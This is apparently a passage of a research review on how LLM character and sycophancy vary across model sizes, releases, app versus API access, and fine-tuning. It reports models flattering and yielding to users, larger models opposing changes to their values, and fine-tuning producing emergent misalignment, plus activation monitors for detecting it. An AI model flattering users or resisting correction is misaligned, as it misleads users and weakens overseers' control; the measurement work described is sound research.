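Two other studies seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether larger models are more coherent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked in both orders and then fitted a model in which each outcome has an average value μ and some random variation σ:

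P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the difference to a probability. If one set of values predicts nearly all the choices, the preferences are coherent. The fit improved steadily as models became larger and more capable.

Larger models also contradicted themselves less often. A model contradicts itself if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. This is strong evidence that their stated preferences are consistent, but the evidence that models act on those preferences is weaker. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they valued most more than 60% of the time, but these choices were hypothetical too.

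The content of the preferences also changed, not always reassuringly. More capable models were less favorable to gaining power by coercion, but also more opposed to having their values changed.

By contrast, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into a consistent part and a scattered part:

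error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency, ranging from 0 for a model that always picks the same wrong answer to 1 for a model whose errors all come from inconsistency. In Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights, incoherence fell on easy questions as the models got larger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy.

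Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when the model's answers vary less. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.60, made up of 0.40 bias and 0.20 variance, and a large model has an error of 0.20, made up of 0.08 bias and 0.12 variance. Incoherence rises from 0.33 to 0.60 because bias falls by a larger proportion than variance.

The two results are compatible because Mazeika and colleagues pooled many answers to find a model's overall preferences, while Hägele and colleagues measured how much individual answers vary. A model could have a clear ranking of outcomes and still respond unpredictably to a hard case. Hägele and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked the same question about being disconnected.

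They also found more incoherence when models reasoned for longer, including across attempts at the same question. This fits the PERSIST results on reasoning. But a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most models, so longer reasoning may be partly a sign of incoherence rather than its cause.

### Two sizes differ in more than size

A trend across sizes shows the effect of size only if nothing else changes along with it. In published model families, something usually does.

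Developers often train a small model to imitate a larger one's output, which is called distillation. A trait the two models share may then have been copied from the larger one, in which case it wouldn't show that the same training produces the same character at any size. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) don't count the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights as independent evidence, because the two smaller ones derive from the largest.

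The small and large models may also come from different releases. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Any difference between them could come from what Meta changed between those releases rather than from their size.

The same training recipe can affect small and large models differently. De Marez and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning made 17 of the 23 models more resistant to pressure, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion weights or fewer. A trained trait may also spread further in large models, as it did when Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on insecure code.

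Model size can be ambiguous because a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token. The largest Qwen3 model in PERSIST has 235 billion weights but uses 22 billion for each token, so it could count as one of the biggest models in the comparison by total weights, or as smaller than the 27-billion-weight Gemma by weights used.

Finally, sycophancy tests often include only the questions a model first answers correctly. A larger model gets more of the hard questions right, so its test may be harder, which would tend to hide any drop in sycophancy with size.

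Comparing sizes within a family removes some of these problems. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (2025) found that larger models in a family kept to assigned personas more consistently, but that Ministral 8B was less consistent than Llama 3.1 8B, which is the same size. A cleaner experiment would use one recipe to train models of several sizes, with several random seeds for each size. PolyPythias did this for base models, but not to study character, and nobody seems to have done it for assistants.

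### A table of families and sizes

To find out whether families keep their order, researchers would need a table with a row for each family, a column for each size and a trait score in every cell. Each score should be an average over many runs and contexts, with its error. Kendall's W then measures how well the columns agree:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here n is the number of families and m is the number of sizes. Each family has a rank at each size, and its total is the sum of those ranks. S is the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. W is 1 if the order is the same at every size and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common.

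*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) used this statistic to compare nine models across five deployment contexts. W averaged 0.66 over 11 traits, ranging from 0.36 for fear to 0.90 for surprise. That average corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.58 between any two contexts.

No one appears to have published such an analysis across sizes for any trait. De Marez et al. and Tosato et al. have collected much of the data it would need, but they report trends with size rather than how the families rank. The five families in the PERSIST size comparison also come from only three developers, since two are Qwen versions and two are Gemma versions.

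Smaller tables do exist. Aamir and Bin Adil asked models trivia questions and then objected to their correct answers. These are the shares of correct answers that the models replaced with wrong ones:

| Family | 1 to 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 to 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.0% | 23.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3 | 34.6% | 44.2% | 31.9% |

Llama gave in more often than the other family at all three sizes, so W is 1. But two families would fall in the same order at three sizes by chance one time in four, and the three Llama models are related, so their results may not be independent. With four unrelated families, the same order at all three sizes would occur by chance only one time in 576.

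Hong and colleagues measured how many of five turns a model got through before it first gave in to a user:

| Scenario | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 72B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defending a position in a debate | 0.83 | 2.44 | 4.90 | 4.85 |
| Challenging a stereotype | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| Correcting a false assumption | 1.93 | 1.45 | 2.35 | 1.90 |

The order stayed the same in two of the three scenarios. It reversed in the debates, but both large models were so close to the maximum of 5 that the reversal means little. The differences on stereotypes are also too small to rely on. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.5 turns, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.15. The order is clear at both sizes only for the false assumptions, where Llama gave in sooner, as it did on the trivia questions.

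However, the order of families may depend on the test. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* found Qwen the most easily swayed of the families it tested. Other traits may not follow families closely. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) measured how far each model's reading of a psychotherapy case differed from the other models' readings. They compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families. The larger model's reading was more distinctive in some families and less distinctive in others. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* likewise found that models from the same provider didn't necessarily have similar questionnaire profiles.

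Large models may also be harder to rank than small ones. Mazeika and colleagues found that preferences became more alike as models became more capable, so a low W could mean that the families had converged.

Aamir and Bin Adil found that the 7-billion-weight Qwen gave in more often to a plain objection than to an emotional one, while the 8-billion-weight Llama did the opposite. None of the five Qwen sizes was more vulnerable to emotional pressure, although the smallest Llama showed no clear difference. A model family may therefore keep a recognizable pattern across sizes while its overall rate of giving in changes.

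The same experiment is a reason not to use a small model to study how a trait works inside a large one. The researchers looked for a direction in the activations that separated giving in from holding firm, and found a usable one only in the models with at least 7 billion weights. Removing it from the 7-billion-weight Qwen reduced the rate of giving in by 4.8 percentage points, but removing the corresponding direction from the 8-billion-weight Llama had no detectable effect. In most cases the small models gave in at least as often as the large ones, so a safety method that targets this direction could fail on them even though the behavior looks the same.

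## Comparing released versions over time

Two sizes of a model rarely differ only in size, and successive releases usually differ in even more ways. Between versions, a company may change the pretraining text, the preference data, the number of weights and the instructions built into its app, and it seldom publishes a full list. The changes in character are real and affect the models people use, but outsiders usually can't tell what caused them.

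OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, and users complained that the new model seemed colder and more mechanical. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared the character of GPT-4o with those of GPT-5.1 and eight models from other developers.

### Choosing one of two traits

Krishna and colleagues borrowed their method from Maiya and colleagues' work on trained personas. A system prompt names two traits, such as "poetic" and "structured", and tells the model to embody one of them without revealing which. A judge, GLM 4.5 Air, then decides from the response which trait the model picked. Each model made 10,256 such choices among 144 traits, so each trait was an option in about 142 of them.

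The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. On the usual scale, the expected chance that trait A beats trait B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a trait's rating. After each contest, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is 1 if the model picked A and 0 if it picked B, and K sets the size of the adjustment. A rating of 1000 is neutral. In GPT-5.1, creative traits such as "playful" averaged 757, and a trait with that rating would beat a neutral one about 20% of the time.

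Because the method makes a model choose between traits, a tendency to agree with everything doesn't raise its scores, as it can on a questionnaire. But the ratings only compare a model's traits with each other, so they can show whether the traits keep the same relative strengths across versions (ipsative stability), but not whether the average level of a trait has changed (mean-level change).

A model can also evidently avoid a trait when it sees the trait named and still show it in ordinary conversation. Every model that Krishna and colleagues compared ranked "sycophantic" among its bottom 15 traits. Yet *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more considerations in support of the user than against and, on average, agreed with participants and flattered them.

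The noise in the rankings is probably modest. With 142 contests, a trait's share of wins has a standard error of at most 4.2 percentage points. If the 144 traits' shares were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that error would equal about six places in the ranking. A trait would then have to move about 17 places between two models before chance was unlikely to explain the change. Two rankings of an unchanged model would correlate at about 0.98. Elo ratings also depend somewhat on the order of the contests, so the noise may be larger than these estimates.

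### How much of the similarity is specific to OpenAI?

The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 have a Spearman correlation of 0.831. The nine current models in the study come from nine different developers, and their rankings still correlate at 0.763 on average, with a range from 0.636 to 0.906. Most of the resemblance between the two OpenAI models therefore comes from a profile that nearly all assistants share.

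A simple model gives a rough idea of how much is left. Suppose a share s of the variation in each model's ranking comes from the shared profile and the rest is specific to the model. The correlation between two models is then

r = s + (1 − s) · c

where c is the correlation between their specific parts. If c averages zero for models from different developers, s is 0.763. For GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, c is then (0.831 − 0.763) / (1 − 0.763), or 0.29. That is a weak resemblance for two models with the same developer and possibly the same pretraining.

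The highest correlation in the study, 0.906, was between GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. By this measure, GPT-5.1 was more similar to a competitor's current model than to its own predecessor.

Both comparisons need some caution. In the model, all assistants follow the shared profile equally closely, but Claude was unusually close to the norm, which raises its correlation with any other typical assistant. GPT-4o is also older than the nine current models, which were all available in early 2026. If assistants have changed since GPT-4o, its correlation with other developers' current models may be lower than 0.763, in which case 0.29 would understate what is specific to OpenAI. Krishna and colleagues published their data, so anyone could calculate GPT-4o's correlations with those models and use them as a fairer baseline.

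The researchers also tested cheaper versions of most models, such as Claude Haiku instead of Claude Opus. They justify this with evidence that models in one family have similar abilities and make similar errors, but this evidence doesn't show that they have similar characters.

### From 29th place to 124th

Individual traits can change rank dramatically even when the correlation is high. "Poetic" fell from 29th in GPT-4o to 124th in GPT-5.1, "idealistic" fell by 62 places, "nostalgic" by 52 and "enthusiastic" by 47. "Patient" rose from 79th to 17th, "structured" from ninth to first, and "conservative" by 61 places. These shifts fit the complaints about a colder model.

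Spearman's formula shows how such moves can hide in a correlation of 0.831. With 144 traits, the squared changes in rank must add up to

Σd² = (1 − 0.831) × 144 × (144² − 1) / 6 ≈ 84,100

which is an average of 584 per trait, or a typical move of about 24 places (the square root of 584). The same calculation for a correlation of 0.763 gives 29 places. So a trait's rank differed between the two OpenAI models by nearly as much as it typically differs between models from rival companies. "Poetic" alone accounts for 11% of the total.

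The correlation stays high because assistants agree closely about the top and bottom of the list. Across the nine current models, the standard deviation of a trait's rank was about 9 places for traits at the top and 16 for those at the bottom, compared with 22.5 for those with an average rank between 51st and 100th. Among the examples Krishna and colleagues give, "poetic" varied most, by 37 places. A developer who wants to detect drift would learn more from traits whose ranks vary widely than from "systematic" or "analytical", which every assistant ranks highly.

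Based on an industry analysis, the researchers think it highly likely that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 share a base model. If so, "poetic" fell 95 places without new pretraining from scratch, and the cause lies in mid-training or post-training. They cite OpenAI tests in which sycophantic responses fell from 14.5% to under 6%. Training against flattery may have made the model less expressive as a side effect, or OpenAI may have wanted a more businesslike assistant. We can't tell from the rankings which explanation is right.

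### Comparing answers to the same prompt

In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured changes without asking models to choose a trait. They took 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and gave them to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini released over about a year. For each prompt, an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the model's answer with one from GPT-4o and decided which was, for example, more confident or more complimentary to the user.

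The researchers call their measure strength. They multiply two quantities, the judge's agreement with the rule "always pick the tested model" beyond what chance would produce, and the share of prompts on which the judge picked one answer over the other. Since chance agreement is 0.5, the first quantity is 2p − 1, where p is the tested model's share of the decided comparisons. The product simplifies to

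strength = (w − l) / n

where w is the number of prompts on which the tested model showed the trait more, l the number on which GPT-4o did, and n the number of all prompts, including ties. If a new version is more confident on 200 of 500 prompts and less confident on 100, its strength is 0.2. With 500 prompts, chance moves the figure by up to about 0.09 either way.

All the models remained fairly similar in how much they brought up ethical considerations. They differed considerably in their use of bold and italic text, both between and within families. The three families became more alike in how they complimented the user.

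Overall, ChatGPT's character changed more over time than Claude's or Gemini's. This was true even though the Claude series switched from the mid-sized Sonnet to the larger Opus, which might have made Claude look less stable.

However, the choice of reference could exaggerate the difference. Every model was compared with GPT-4o, which was also the first ChatGPT version in the series, so ChatGPT started at zero, where the scale is most sensitive. Suppose the amount of a trait in an answer varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a new version raises its average by 1. If the old version matched GPT-4o, strength rises from 0 to 0.52. If the old version was already 2 above GPT-4o, the same change raises strength only from 0.84 to 0.97. A Claude model that always used far more bold text than GPT-4o could therefore change considerably with little effect on its measured strength. Comparing each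 version with its predecessor would avoid this.

The judge model also belongs to one of the families it rated. Findeis and colleagues checked for bias toward its own family and found some, but not enough to change the overall findings.

A fixed list of traits can also miss the most conspicuous change in a release. Findeis and colleagues recount that flawed personality training once made OpenAI's models mention goblins far too often, a habit that no standard questionnaire covers. Their software can search two sets of answers for differences that aren't on the list and add them. Any trait found this way needs a second test on new prompts.

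### Changes under the same name

A model can change while its name stays the same. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* VentureBeat reported that GPT-4's success rate on a question about whether a number was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5 improved. GPT-4 also became harder to trick into breaking its rules.

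Many readers took this as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that its behavior had changed on certain prompts, but that there was no evidence it had lost abilities, since slightly different prompts would still bring them out.

A test can make a small change in a model's habits look like a collapse in ability. If every number in the test is prime, a model that used to guess "prime" when unsure and now guesses "not prime" will see its score fall from 100% to 0%, although it knows no less than before. Tests of character can have the same flaw. If the user is wrong in every conversation, a sycophancy test can't distinguish a model that has become better at spotting errors from one that has started to contradict everybody. Including users who are right would separate the two.

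Companies sometimes explain why a model's character changed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because users complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, even plainly harmful ones. OpenAI admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate ratings in training, according to Губайловский's Russian news report from November 2026, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. The name "GPT-4o" therefore refers to several models with different characters, and a study that gives only this name leaves some doubt about which one it tested.

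Two versions of a model can share a name at the same time. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Chatbot Arena was evaluating an experimental version that differed from the public one. Findeis and colleagues compared the two by having the public version answer the same prompts. With the public version as the reference, the experimental version's strength was 0.97 for verbosity and 0.95 for enthusiasm. By the formula, it must have been wordier on at least 97% of the prompts. Anyone who chose Maverick because they liked its manner on Chatbot Arena would have received a noticeably different assistant.

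### Old findings, new models

If character changes between releases, published findings about it may go out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results by release date and calculated

e = fitted effect on September 30, 2026 / effect in the original paper

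A finding counted as expired if e was 0.2 or less. Of the 50 findings, 22 had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 had persisted and 3 had become stronger.

The findings that no longer hold were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing references. Those that persisted or grew stronger mostly concern preferences and judgment. This is some evidence that dispositions last longer than errors, perhaps because developers can easily spot a fake reference but may not notice or mind a bias in the model's taste.

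Sycophancy fell in one respect and rose in another. Newer models have largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenges them, but their praise follows the user's preferences more than before. The Russian report's headline, that models flatter more and more, fits only the second result. An overall sycophancy score could have stayed level despite both changes.

The speed of change varied greatly. Губайловский reports that findings that stopped holding had lasted about 16 months on average. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic about six weeks after researchers described the behavior, while the tendency to portray Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

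Some of the fading may not reflect any change in the models. Findings often become widely cited because they are striking, and striking results tend to be overestimates that shrink when repeated. The fitted trend also combines models from different developers, so it doesn't show that any one developer's models have improved. As Queen and Zou point out, a finding can expire and still hold strongly for particular models.

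*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also plotted sycophancy against release date. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but the upward trend since 2024 has been small and not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Even if the trend were real, models would take about ten years to match the chatbots that the researchers had deliberately made more sycophantic. But the trend is an average across companies, so it could stay nearly flat while one developer's models became less sycophantic and another's became more so.

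### The app and the developer interface

Most researchers test models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly to a model. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company may add a system prompt, safety filters, memory of earlier conversations, and routing, which decides which model answers. Changing any of these can alter the assistant's behavior even if the weights stay the same.

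Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave four assistants the same prompts through both access modes. The prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In 1,000 of the posts, other users had decided the writer was at fault. GPT-4o judged whether each answer validated the writer, softened its criticism or accepted the writer's framing of events.

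For a fourth measure, the researchers presented 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side, and asked for a one-word verdict. An assistant showed moral sycophancy if it cleared both sides of blame. The rates across all four measures were:

| Assistant | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

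The assistants rank differently in the API and the apps. DeepSeek is the most sycophantic through the API but third in the apps, while Claude moves from last to second. The rank correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. Four assistants are too few for a precise estimate, but the result is a good reason not to assume that an API ranking applies to the apps.

Random variation is unlikely to explain the differences between the apps and the APIs. Klem and Peters sent every prompt through the apps three times, in separate conversations. The judge gave the same label all three times in 76% of cases, so single answers varied a good deal. Yet for 15 of the 16 combinations of assistant and measure, all three runs led to the same conclusion about the difference. Minimizing the API's randomness didn't change the conclusions for the three assistants that allowed it.

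Differences on single measures were sometimes larger than the overall differences. Claude softened its criticism 31 percentage points more often in the app than through the API, and ChatGPT accepted the writer's framing 30 points more often. DeepSeek's moral sycophancy was instead lower in the app, at 43.0% compared with 82.3% through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that this may partly reflect a greater emphasis on social harmony in the culture where DeepSeek developed. But the same company offers both the app and the API, so culture alone can't explain why they differ. Different system prompts seem at least as likely a cause, though the experiment can't test either explanation.

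The moral measure also has a weakness, since an assistant that never blames anyone would score 100%. Part of DeepSeek's difference could therefore come from a change in how readily it assigns blame, rather than in how much it favors the user. Checking how often an assistant blames both sides would help distinguish the two.

In an earlier experiment described by Klem and Peters, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and ChatGPT, so the effects of model version and access mode can be compared. A judge rated the intensity of any sycophancy from 1 to 3. GPT-4o averaged 1.98 through the API and 1.66 in ChatGPT, and GPT-5 averaged 0.77 and 0.78.

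The new version was much less sycophantic in both settings, but the drop was 1.21 points through the API and only 0.88 in ChatGPT. A researcher who used only the API would have seen the right direction but overestimated the improvement for ordinary users by more than a third. Comparing an API result with an app result could be even more misleading. Someone who tested ChatGPT-5.3 through its API and later tested the same model in the app would have reported an 18-point rise on Klem and Peters's measure.

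Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-4o more sycophantic through the API than in the app, whereas Klem and Peters found more sycophancy in three of the four apps. Kirgis and colleagues concentrated on open praise, while Klem and Peters concentrated on gentler forms of accommodation. The studies also tested different models, and Kirgis and colleagues reported no significance test for the difference between the API and the app.

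Memory makes the app even harder to test. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that models usually agreed more when they had information about the user. Memory profiles, which summarize what an assistant knows about someone, had the largest effect and raised this kind of sycophancy by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Klem and Peters started a new conversation for every prompt, as most testers do. A long-time user may well get a more agreeable assistant than such tests would show, and the assistant may become more agreeable as its memory fills up, even if the company never updates the model.

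### Keeping the test the same

The judge can change between two tests as well. Many LLM judges are commercial products that their makers update and eventually withdraw. The difference between an old score and a new one is then

measured change = change in the model + change in the judge + change in the surrounding software + noise

and only the first term is drift.

Replacing people with an LLM judge has a similar effect. Findeis and colleagues compared the preferences of different raters on the same 10,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4 Turbo favored the wordier answer with a strength of 0.38, compared with 0.30 to 0.32 for human experts and 0.37 for other people. If a company used experts to rate one version and GPT-4 Turbo to rate the next, some of the apparent change in quality would come from the judge's stronger bias toward wordy answers.

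The simplest way to keep a change of judge from affecting the comparison is to save the models' answers as well as their scores. A new judge can then rate the old and new answers together. Saved answers can also be studied after a model becomes unavailable. Findeis and colleagues could no longer use the experimental version of Maverick, but they could still study it because the Chatbot Arena team had published its answers.

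An open model can serve as a control. A researcher who keeps a copy of its weights and software knows that it hasn't changed, and can test it alongside the commercial assistant on both dates:

estimated drift = (assistant's new score − assistant's old score) − (control's new score − control's old score)

If the control's score rises by 5 points, the test has probably changed, and a 7-point rise in the assistant's score is much weaker evidence that the assistant has changed. This extends Kaplan's null test, in which he tested the same weights twice, to a period of months. The control's own noise adds to the uncertainty, so it needs as many prompts as the assistant, and several controls would be better than one. A control also can't correct for changes inside the company's app. To find those, the researcher would have to test both the app and a dated version of the model through the API each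 time. If the company has left that API version unchanged, a shift that appears only in the app could come from a new model or from new instructions and memory, and an outsider couldn't tell which.

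## Forecasting later behavior from earlier measurements

If a model's character is at all stable, an earlier test should help predict later behavior. A developer might want to predict how a fine-tuned model will behave on topics outside the test, how more training will change it, or how the next release will differ from the current one. Predictions across topics have the most support, which comes from experiments that fine-tuned five models many times. The evidence on further training comes from a large benchmark of fine-tuning results and a study of checkpoints from 30 model lines, but the checkpoint study covers only sycophancy. The evidence on releases comes mainly from four versions of GPT-5.

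### From one topic to others

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give either unsafe advice or sycophantic answers. For unsafe advice, the training data covered medicine or extreme sports, and the tests also covered cooking, cybersecurity, home repairs and social problems. For sycophancy, the training data covered law or medicine, and the tests also covered finance, security and sports. They repeated the training with many settings, including learning rates that differed by a factor of a million, so some models hardly learned the behavior and others showed it almost every time.

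The rate of the behavior on the trained topic predicted its rate on each other topic along a line:

Φ⁻¹(p other) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p trained)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The intercept α sets how common the behavior is on the other topic when it occurs half the time on the trained one. The slope β sets how much the converted rate on the other topic rises when the converted rate on the trained topic rises by 1.

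In an invented case, α = −0.5 and β = 0.6. If a model gives unsafe advice on 50% of medical questions, the right side is −0.5, which corresponds to a rate of about 31% on the other topic. If it gives unsafe advice on 84% of medical questions, the right side is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, which corresponds to about 54%.

In the main analysis, one line per pair of topics fitted all five models well, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs. To test whether the lines could forecast results they hadn't been fitted to, the researchers refitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. R² was negative in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, meaning that the line did worse than always guessing the fifth model's own average. That is a demanding comparison, since nobody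 would know that average in advance.

The two medians make sycophancy look much easier to predict, but the typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits. R² depends on how widely the outcomes are spread as well as on the error:

R² = 1 − error² / spread²

An error of 10 points gives an R² of 0.94 if the standard deviation of the rates is 40 points, and 0.67 if it is 17. These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers calculated R² on the probit scale. A developer choosing between two similar fine-tunes, with rates perhaps five points apart, would learn little from a forecast with a 10-point error.

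The line also doesn't fit every model. OLMo 3 had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other four models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. Changing the judge would require a new line too. Of the same 547,000 answers, 25.4% were unsafe under the study's main grading instructions and 4.3% under those from the original work on emergent misalignment.

Most training settings moved a model along the line instead of off it. A lower learning rate, for example, reduced unsafe advice on other topics mainly by reducing it on the trained topic. The choice of layers to train made more difference. For unsafe advice, training only the last three layers gave a lower slope than training only the first three in all ten topic pairs. From medicine to home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three.

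A lower slope doesn't guarantee that the behavior spreads less to other topics, because the intercept may differ too. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore paired runs that had nearly the same rate on the trained topic. In pairs where that rate was at least 50%, training the last layers instead of the first lowered the rate on other topics by a median of 28 points. The median across all pairs was only 2 points, because many of the runs had barely learned the behavior.

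These predictions are about other topics at the same moment, so the developer still has to train the model and test it on one topic before the line is useful.

### Why trained-in sycophancy spreads so evenly

For sycophancy, the line was close to α = 0 and β = 1 regardless of which layers the researchers trained. A model that learned to flatter users on 60% of legal questions would do so on about 60% of questions about finance or sports.

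Ordinary sycophancy is much less consistent. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai presented the same exchanges in several formats and measured how often models changed a verdict on a moral story after a user disagreed. In 11 of 17 finished models, largely the same stories made the model give in whether the exchange used plain speaker labels or the model's own chat format, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.96. In the other six, the correlations were only 0.18 to 0.54. Every post-trained model they tested gave in less when the exchange was presented as a narrated description. Kocielnik and colleagues also found that differences in sycophancy between prompt settings did not recur across conversations.

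One possible explanation is that strong training overwhelms differences between prompts. For example, if a model gives in on 20% of one kind of prompt and 80% of another (−0.84 and 0.84 on the probit scale), and training adds 2.5 to both, the rates become 95% and almost 100%. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the line also held for models with moderate rates.

The form of the questions probably matters more. In the examples that Mukherjee and colleagues give, a user introduces himself by name and states a mistaken belief, and the model enthusiastically agrees. If the questions on other topics had the same form, the model could have learned to agree whenever someone states a belief that way. Dubiński and colleagues found that training can tie a behavior closely to cues in the prompt. The even spread across topics is therefore weak evidence about how the model would respond to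 a bad essay or to a user who objects to a correct answer.

### Does the internal signal come first?

Changes in a model's character might be detectable in its activations before they appear in its answers. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, also used them to monitor and predict character changes during fine-tuning. If a model's activations move toward a trait's direction, the model should show more of that trait in its behavior.

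Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested a version with seven directions on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The traits were honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, sycophancy, confidence and corrigibility, which means accepting correction. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they gave the model 115 neutral prompts and averaged its activations just before it answered. The drift on each trait was

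Δs = (h − h₀) · d

where h is the current average, h₀ the average before fine-tuning and d the trait's direction.

For each model, a predictor was fitted on four datasets to estimate the share of misaligned answers from the seven drifts, then tested on three other datasets. The predictors missed four of the 217 checkpoints at which more than 6% of answers were misaligned, and wrongly flagged five of the other 251. A monitor with a single "evil" direction, as in the work on persona vectors, missed eight and raised 64 false alarms. A monitor with seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humor and formality, missed 37% of the misaligned checkpoints, so the choice of traits mattered.

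The signal was much less useful as an advance warning. The monitor raised the alarm before the behavior crossed 6% in four of the 24 training runs that became misaligned, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, but the researchers tested only every tenth step, so they could have missed a lead of less than ten steps. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed 6%, which suggests that the activations sometimes change first.

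For skills, researchers have found internal signs that appear before the skill itself. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined how Pythia models learn to copy repeated sequences. After 1.07 billion tokens the models could hardly do it, but an internal component that the skill builds on was already at about ten times its starting level. By the next public checkpoint, the skill had appeared. The researchers knew which component to watch because earlier work had explained how the skill works. No one seems to have identified a comparable early component for flattery or self-interest.

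The monitor may still be useful as a check that takes little compute, because it doesn't require generating and judging answers at each checkpoint. Nghiem and colleagues also showed that its predictions depend on more than how far the activations move. They trained each model once on dangerous advice about extreme sports and once on safe answers to the same questions. In Llama, training on the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the dangerous advice, yet every safely trained model gave misaligned answers less than 0.5% of the time. The monitor correctly predicted much less misalignment from the safe training, because the seven drifts formed a different pattern.

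On the test data, honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility together led to the same decisions as all seven traits, so the sycophancy direction was unnecessary there. But none of the three is a general warning sign, because the most predictive traits varied from model to model. The models' rankings of the traits by importance had a median correlation of 0.04.

The calibration can fail when the training changes. The monitor missed about 22% of misaligned checkpoints when fine-tuning updated all the weights instead of an adapter. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model outside the calibration data, it missed every misaligned checkpoint, though refitting it on that model's own data reduced the misses to 16%. It also failed on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning.

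### Forecasts made before training

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the effects of fine-tuning from the training data alone. For each combination of 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 unwanted behaviors, they predicted whether the training would increase the behavior more than harmless training does. They measured the outcome with multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned option. To make the test realistic, they fitted their forecasting methods on weaker models and tested them on five stronger ones, with new datasets.

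The forecasts were scored by AUROC, the chance that a case in which the behavior increased received a higher forecast than one in which it didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly.

A more structured method reached 0.80. An LLM rated how coherently the dataset pushed toward the behavior in question and how strongly it pushed toward misbehavior of any kind. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how often the behavior had increased in past training runs and how often the model showed it before training.

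The gain is moderate. The behavior increased in 22% of the test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would give an average squared error of about 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78), compared with 0.134 for the structured method.

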